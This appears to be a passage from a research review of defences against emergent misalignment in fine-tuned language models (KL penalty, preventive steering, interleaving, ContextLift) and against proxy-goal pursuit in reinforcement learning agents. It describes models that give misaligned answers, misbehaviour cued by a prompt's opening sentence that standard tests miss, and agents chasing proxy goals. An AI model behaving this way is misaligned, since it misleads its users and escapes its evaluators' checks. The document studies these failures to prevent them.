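- An *activation penalty* discourages changes to the model's internal activations.
- *Preventive steering* adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. As in inoculation prompting, this leaves training with less to change.
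- *Interleaving* mixes ordinary helpful conversations into the customer's data, here 5% extra.

They also tried choosing the helpful conversations. For each one, they compared the loss of an aligned model with the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models, and scored it by

(misaligned loss − aligned loss)/(aligned loss + a small constant)

A high score means that the answer is much less likely under misaligned models, so training on it should push the model away from misalignment. Refusals scored highly but were excluded because they made the trained models less coherent.

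The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over four datasets: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. The last column shows whether the model still learned the narrow task in its training data.

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the training domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
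| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Activation penalty | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Interleaving, chosen examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |

The KL penalty and preventive steering kept models coherent, but the models also learned the narrow task less well. Part of the benefit could therefore come from learning less, as with a low learning rate. The medical data allow a rough check. The KL penalty reduced misaligned medical answers from 52% to 36%. If the general misalignment rate had followed a line with a slope of 1, it would have fallen from 20% to about 10%. It fell to 1.6%, so the penalty seems to have done more than slow the learning.

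The KL penalty's drawbacks were clearer on harmless tasks. Kaczér and colleagues invented algebra problems in which the usual symbols swap meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Models given ordinary fine-tuning solved 30% to 38% of the three harder kinds, but models trained with the penalty never solved more than 1%. The penalty did no harm on reading questions in Faroese, so it may be a problem only when a task contradicts what the model already knows.

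Preventive steering did no harm on either of those tasks, but it failed in reinforcement learning. Training on school mathematics normally raised a small model's accuracy from 66% to 91%. With weak steering, accuracy stayed at 66%, and with strong steering it fell to 38%. The steering probably spoiled the attempts the model was learning from, and interleaving did not cause this loss of accuracy.

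The ranking is less certain for larger models. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, 5% of chosen examples reduced misalignment from 35–41% to 4–8% on the three advice datasets, but randomly picked examples did slightly better on two of them. Each figure comes from a single run.

These defences require different kinds of knowledge. A developer can use the KL penalty without knowing what might go wrong, but for the same reason it also blocks wanted changes. Preventive steering needs a direction for the unwanted trait, so the developer has to name the trait first. The same is true of *BLOCK-EM*, which identifies internal features that control misalignment and discourages the model from strengthening them. It reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six domains without making the model worse at the target task. Choosing examples for interleaving requires misaligned models for comparison,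 but these can come from other domains. Kaczér and colleagues used models trained on bad advice to choose the examples for the insecure-code test, and misalignment still fell from 4.0% to 0.3%.

### What the added examples have to show

Other studies disagree about whether interleaving works. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* traces much of the disagreement to the short standard test questions, because lengthening them changes the measured misalignment considerably. Dubiński and colleagues found that mixed data can leave misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the bad examples, so tests without such prompts would not detect it.

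Mai and Kaczér (2026) then confirmed in *ContextLift* that their own team's defence had this weakness. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad advice and added 20% generic helpful conversations. The rate of misaligned answers to general questions fell to between 1.9% and 5.6%. When they put one sentence about the user's situation before each question, such as a medical remark for the model trained on medical advice, the rate rose to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for legal and 58.2% for medical advice.

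They explain this as a spurious correlation. In the mixed data, sentences about a medical situation come only before bad answers, so the model can use them as a cue for answering badly. Adding more generic examples cannot correct this, because none of them pairs a medical situation with a good answer. ContextLift creates such pairs automatically by taking opening sentences from the customer's prompts and attaching them to half of the helpful conversations, leaving the answers unchanged. With medical data, a request for a packing list might follow a sentence about the user's blood pressure, and the answer would still be a good packing list.

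| Examples added to the bad advice | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half with sentences from everyday chats | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half with sentences from the customer's data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

The figures are for misaligned answers to general questions that follow a sentence about the training domain. The models still gave bad advice when asked for it in that domain, so the method restricted the behaviour without preventing the narrow task. Repeating helpful conversations without adding new sentences did not help. Sentences from everyday chats accounted for most of the improvement, which suggests that the model had partly learned to misbehave whenever a user described a situation before asking a question.

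A developer can use ContextLift without knowing the domain or whether the data are harmful. However, the method relies on the cue being a sentence at the start of the prompt. It would miss a cue in the system prompt or the output format unless the customer's prompts contained that cue, and some datasets have no opening sentences to copy. Mai and Kaczér tested only one model.

Interleaving and ContextLift also show when the formula for predicting spread fails. Mukherjee and colleagues varied the size of their datasets but trained only on examples of the persona. Adding examples that separate the narrow rule from the broad one can sharply reduce the rate elsewhere while barely changing the rate in the training domain. A line fitted to the unmixed data would then predict too high a rate elsewhere.

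### Searching for situations where two goals conflict

In reinforcement learning, the equivalent examples are situations where the proxy goal and the intended goal require different behaviour. Placing the coin randomly creates such situations in CoinRun, but the designers did this only because they already suspected that the coin's position was the problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues train agents against an adversary that searches for such situations without being given the proxy goal.

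They divide levels into two kinds. In a *non-distinguishing* level, every policy (way of choosing actions) that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. In a *distinguishing* level, some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than *C* short of the best true reward. In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, the share of distinguishing levels rises from *t* in training to *d* in deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing.

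Rare distinguishing levels can have little effect on ordinary training because they barely change the average reward. Suppose reward runs from 0 to 1 and training stops within ε of the best possible average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if *t* is no greater than ε, training can produce an agent that always pursues the proxy and whose average reward in deployment falls short by more than *d* × *C*. If *d* is 90% and *C* is 0.5, for example, the shortfall exceeds 0.45.

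In *minimax regret* training, an adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret (its shortfall from the best achievable reward) is largest, so the worst case matters rather than the average. If an agent's regret is 0.5 in 1% of levels and zero in the rest, its average regret is 0.005, but an adversary that picks only the high-regret levels raises the average to 0.5.

The second theorem states that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible also earns a reward within ε of the best possible in deployment. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on any levels the adversary could pick, including the deployment levels. The guarantee covers only levels available to the adversary.

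Real adversaries have to find the bad levels, and those in the experiments did this by storing levels with high estimated regret and training the agent on them repeatedly. A more advanced version also edited stored levels to make similar ones. In a maze where the cheese is usually in the corner, all versions taught the agent to seek the cheese when 1% of the generated levels were distinguishing. Ordinary training needed about ten times that share. The editing adversary succeeded in all three games with as few as 1 distinguishing level in 100,000, as long as it was given the best achievable reward for each level.

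Developers usually have to estimate the highest reward achievable in a level, for instance from the highest score the agent has ever achieved there. In a game with keys and chests, this estimate made the editing adversary do worse than ordinary training. The agent rarely reached a high score by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate of its regret was too low in the levels that mattered. If the generator produced no distinguishing levels, the method worked only when edits could create them.

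The developer does not need to know the proxy goal or which levels would expose it. But the reward must accurately reflect the intended goal in those levels, which may be difficult for a goal such as honesty, where unusual situations are also the hardest to judge.

### Measuring how an agent responds to its training situations

An adversary finds bad levels by watching how the agent performs. *Susceptibilities* are a way to look for important training situations by examining the network's internals. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended them from language models to reinforcement learning.

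The method builds on the local learning coefficient λ, which measures how precisely a network's weights have to be set. In reinforcement learning, regret takes the place of loss. Let λ_*C* be the part of this complexity that belongs to one component of the network, such as a layer. Now suppose that a small share *h* of training episodes switched to one particular starting situation *s*. The susceptibility of the component to that situation is approximately

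the rate of change of λ_*C* as *h* increases from zero

The value is positive if more training from *s* would make the component more complex, and negative if more training would make the component simpler. Elliott and colleagues estimate this value without retraining the agent. They sample many sets of weights close to the current ones and calculate how regret from *s* varies with overall regret.

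In one study, agents controlled a mouse looking for cheese on an open 11-by-11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the rest. During training, agents typically moved up or left at random at first, then headed for the corner, and finally headed for the cheese wherever it was. Reaching the corner was a proxy goal that further training corrected.

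In the first stage, an agent acts the same way wherever the cheese is, but its susceptibilities already distinguish the starts where moving up and left can reach the cheese from most others. A few other starts also stand out. In these, either the cheese is immediately to the right of the corner and the mouse is by the left wall, or the cheese is just below the corner and the mouse is in the top row. Elliott and colleagues removed these starts from training to see whether they mattered, and the share of agents that reached the final stage fell from 91% to 67%. When they instead removed the mirror-image starts at the opposite corner, the share was 89%.

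The experiment shows that susceptibilities can pick out influential situations before behaviour reveals them. It is less clear whether the network's internal structure explains why these situations are influential. An agent that heads for the corner in these starts ends up next to the cheese, so a single random move can earn the reward and teach it something new. The starts at the opposite corner lack this advantage. A closer control would remove other starts with the cheese beside the top-left corner.

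Susceptibilities also revealed changes after behaviour had settled. When agents first reached the final stage, their networks seemed to process starts differently if the corner-seeking policy already handled them. This difference faded and λ fell, although the agents' behaviour hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network first mixed an old method with a new one, then simplified the mixture. Some of their evidence does not fit this explanation. In one set of runs, a separate test of how hard it was to redirect the agents found a larger difference between directions in agents that had skipped the corner-seeking stage than in those that had not.

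A developer can use susceptibilities without naming the wrong goal, but must still choose which changes in training to examine. Elliott and colleagues could examine every possible starting situation on a small grid, which would be impossible for a language model. They also informally tried to use the measurements to design a better mix of starting situations, but got no clear result.
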